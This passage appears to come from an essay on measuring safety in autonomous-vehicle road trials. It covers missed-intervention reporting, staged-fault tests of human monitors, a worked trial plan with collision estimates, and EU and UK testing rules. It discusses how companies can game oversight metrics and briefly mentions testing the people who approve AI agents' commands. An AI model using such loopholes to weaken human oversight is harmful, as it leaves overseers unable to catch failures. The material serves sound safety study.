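*Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020) recommends that companies publish how often safety drivers fail to react to a problem. That figure depends on how thoroughly a company reviews its recordings. If the car runs a red light on an empty road and the driver doesn't intervene, there may be no complaint or damage to reveal the failure. A company that watches none of its recordings can truthfully report that it found no missed interventions. Companies should therefore also publish how many hours they reviewed, and the safety authority should choose the recordings at random. Searching the logs for close passes can find more missed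 interventions, but not those in which the sensors failed to detect the other road user.

Measures of harm from testing should include injuries to monitors and collisions caused by takeovers, as well as crashes caused by the software. The same article argues that testing should be at least as safe as ordinary human driving. Harm is the outcome that matters most to the public, but serious harm is too rare to guide a small trial, since even a mediocre driver would be expected to go a thousand miles without a crash.

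Simulating what would have happened without a takeover discourages a company from claiming that its software needed no help, but the company can still choose what counts as a failure. It should report how close each replay came to a collision, lock the simulator's settings before the trial, and let the safety authority rerun a sample of replays. Engineers may still prefer late takeovers because these make the replay results more certain, so the written takeover conditions are still necessary.

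Raw intervention counts are useful for finding faults and judging monitors' workload. A sudden fall in the count may mean the system has improved, but it should still prompt a review of recordings.

### Testing monitors with staged faults

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a company has to consider its software's expected failures together with how well people supervise the software in practice. An engineer can test that supervision by staging faults, such as making the car drift, brake late or ignore a dummy, and recording whether the person monitoring it takes over in time. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends running these tests on closed courses or in simulators, and never on public roads.

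Suppose 20 monitors each encounter three staged faults, and together they respond in time to 57 of the 60. Their success rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%. This rules out very poor supervision but doesn't prove that supervision is excellent. The company would need 299 timely responses in a row to show with 95% confidence that monitors respond in time to at least 99% of such faults.

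The interval also treats every fault as an independent test, although monitors differ. If one monitor missed all three faults and the other 19 missed none, the 95% average would hide an urgent problem with that one monitor.

Repeating the test can make a weak crew look good. Suppose a crew must respond in time to at least 57 of 60 faults to pass. A crew that would respond in time to 90% of such faults in the long run has a 14% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 52% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company should choose the faults and the pass mark beforehand and publish the results of every attempt.

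Monitors who know a fault is coming will perform unusually well. Spreading each monitor's three faults over three two-hour sessions, with none in some sessions and two in others, makes the timing harder to guess. An average of one fault every two hours is still far more frequent than most real dangers, so the results will probably overstate how well monitors do at work. The test should involve the same engineers, forms and rules as an ordinary drive, because a monitor who fears a reprimand for taking over at work may react promptly in a test where takeovers are welcome.

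Adding harmless oddities can help distinguish deterrence from inattention. Suppose the sessions also contain 240 small drifts that the car corrects by itself. In the first year, monitors respond in time to 95% of the faults and take over needlessly in 40% of the harmless drifts. A year later, the figures are 85% and 20%. In signal detection theory, the monitors' sensitivity, or ability to tell faults from harmless drifts, has barely changed, from 1.90 to 1.88, but their criterion has risen from −0.70 to −0.10, which means they have become less willing to act. If they had responded to 85% of the faults but still taken over in 40% of the harmless drifts, their sensitivity would have fallen to 1.29, which would suggest tiredness, distraction or poor training.

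In this example, the clearest warning of deterrence is the fall in needless takeovers from 96 to 48, which a manager might welcome. That fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the fall in timely responses from 57 to 51 fairly easily could be.

Staging faults is easier with AI agents because software can intercept a dangerous command after a person approves it. Anthropic's coding study did something similar by inserting a dangerous command into each tester's session. A company could run such a test during ordinary work to see how people behave when they are busy and don't expect to be tested.

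### A worked trial plan

Suppose a company wants to record 1,000 complete 10-mile runs of new software on city streets. It expects its monitors, who may take over whenever they like, to interrupt one run in five. It would need 1,250 runs on average to get 1,000 complete ones, but 1,280 to be 95% sure of getting them. If the company budgets for 1,280 runs before the trial begins, monitors can interrupt about 250 of them without putting the trial behind schedule.

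The additional runs don't replace the missing outcomes, so the engineers also simulate what would have happened after each takeover and report the simulated results beside those of the complete runs.

The company also estimates the risk of collisions before the test starts. Suppose replays from earlier tests suggest that the software would collide once every 20,000 miles if nobody intervened. Over 12,800 miles, the company should expect 0.64 situations that would end in a collision without a takeover. The following figures assume that monitors handle real dangers as well as they handled the staged faults, and that every missed intervention ends in a collision.

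| Monitors' timely responses | Expected collisions in the trial |
|---|---|
| 95%, the measured rate | 0.032 |
| 86%, the bottom of the interval | 0.089 |

If ordinary drivers have one collision every 200,000 miles, including minor ones, they would have about 0.064 collisions over the same distance. At the measured rate, the trial is half as dangerous as ordinary driving, but at the bottom of the interval it is about 40% more dangerous. The safety authority could reasonably demand a second monitor in each car or a lower top speed before approving the trial.

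The plan also needs a stopping rule. The company agrees to pause the trial after three collisions, counting simulated and real ones together, because a limit on takeovers would give everyone a new reason to avoid them. The software has a 3% chance of reaching the collision limit during the trial if it is as good as the company believes, and a 95% chance if it is ten times worse. Any injury pauses the trial immediately, and the safety authority decides whether to resume.

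At an average speed of 20 mph, the driving takes 640 hours. The safety authority watches a random 5% of it, or 32 hours, in one-minute clips, which gives 96 clips for each of the 20 monitors. A monitor who is distracted for one minute in every 20 has less than a 1% chance of looking attentive in all 96. Reviewing 256 takeovers at 15 minutes each takes another 64 hours. The total is 96 hours, or 15% of the driving time, which is substantial but not impossible.

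### What rules and standards require now

Lawmakers and standards bodies have focused on whether monitors can intervene and paid little attention to whether they face consequences for doing so. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU AI Act's human oversight rule, requires high-risk AI systems to let people override their output and stop them safely. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. This may reduce over-trust, but not a monitor's fear of being reprimanded for intervening.

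Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act governs tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Its amended form has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A company needs an approved testing plan, but in many cases 30 days without an official response counts as approval. The people who oversee the test must have the "necessary capacity, training and authority". After a serious incident, the company must act immediately to reduce the danger, or suspend or end the test.

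A monitor with the authority to stop a test could still lose a bonus for doing so. Article 60 of the EU AI Act gives more explicit protection to test subjects, who may withdraw "without any resulting detriment". Applying the same wording to monitors who intervene would create a short no-fault rule. Article 60 also limits a test to six months, with a possible six-month extension. This reduces people's exposure to the system, but it could increase the pressure to collect data without pauses if the company hasn't allowed time for them.

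For cars, the EU relies mainly on separate vehicle laws. *Article 60a* of the EU AI Act now lets member states create frameworks for testing AI in such products on real roads. These frameworks must include Article 60's requirement for qualified overseers, but not its condition that people can reverse the system's decisions. A driver can't reverse a collision the way a recruiter can reverse software's rejection of a job applicant.

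Britain has relied on guidance, set out in a code, for trials with a safety driver. Companies that follow the code need no permit, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* explains, although failing to follow it may affect their liability. The code's November 2023 version says the law requires a driver who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. The word "willing" comes close to addressing whether drivers are deterred from intervening, but that version sets no rule on how companies pay or discipline them. It does recommend measuring drivers' performance and recording the time of each intervention. Reviewers could use those records to find late takeovers, but managers could also use them to identify the drivers who intervene most often.

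The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records a June 2026 update to the code, made to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements". A new British specification, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), covers whether companies can rely on drivers' ability to override the software, including in "proactive takeovers". A separate scheme, described in Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026), allows commercial pilots with no safety driver.

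The main industry standard is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), known as J3018. It covers safety drivers inside the car but not remote monitors, because SAE thought too little was known about remote testing. It also does not cover collecting data on drivers' performance. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends the standard but calls it "a bit light" on measuring whether drivers reduce the risk, and notes that it seems to assume training will be enough.

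SAE incorporated the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance into J3018. The guidance addresses inattention in detail, with a baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours, a ban on personal devices and monitoring of the driver's attention. It is much weaker on incentives. It recommends that companies encourage staff to share safety concerns openly and let drivers take breaks when they need them, but it doesn't forbid penalizing drivers for needless takeovers or paying them bonuses for uninterrupted miles.

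### When interventions do harm

Critics could object that a policy like this would produce too many interventions, which can themselves cause accidents. A test car that brakes hard may surprise the driver behind. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 mph and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both brake at 0.7 g, the second driver needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision. If the test car brakes at only 0.3 g and the second vehicle still brakes at 0.7 g, about 6 metres is enough. Monitors who act early can usually brake gently, while those who wait may have to brake hard, so the danger of sudden braking is partly an argument for earlier takeovers.

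Early takeovers still carry some risk, especially when a monitor steers suddenly. In the worked plan, monitors take over about 256 times and should prevent about 0.61 collisions. If one takeover in 10,000 causes a collision, those takeovers would cause about 0.026 collisions. They would do as much harm as good only if about one in 420 caused a collision of similar severity. A company can check this by counting collisions and near misses just after takeovers, and can retrain monitors or revise any takeover condition that leads to them.

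A more serious objection is that engineers learn less when a monitor always corrects a drift early, because they don't find out whether the software could have recovered. Neither silent running nor a dummy on a track fully replaces that experience. But takeovers can help train the software, as they did in Huang and colleagues' simulator experiments. Companies that want to study recoveries on public roads can begin with mild errors at low speed, where even a failed recovery would do little damage.

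Interruptions could also make a trial take longer. If monitors in the worked plan interrupted 40% of runs instead of 20%, the company would have only about 770 complete runs after its planned 1,280, and would need roughly 1,670 runs in total to get 1,000 complete ones. The plan should say in advance whether the company will pay for more runs, publish the smaller result or stop to improve the software. If most takeovers happen after the software does the same odd but harmless thing, fixing that behavior may take less time than another 390 runs.

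In a two-year programme, 28% more driving would add nearly seven months unless the company used more cars. If the finished system would prevent accidents, people might die because of that delay. But the company can reduce the delay by spending money, whereas asking monitors to wait before intervening shifts the risk to passers-by.
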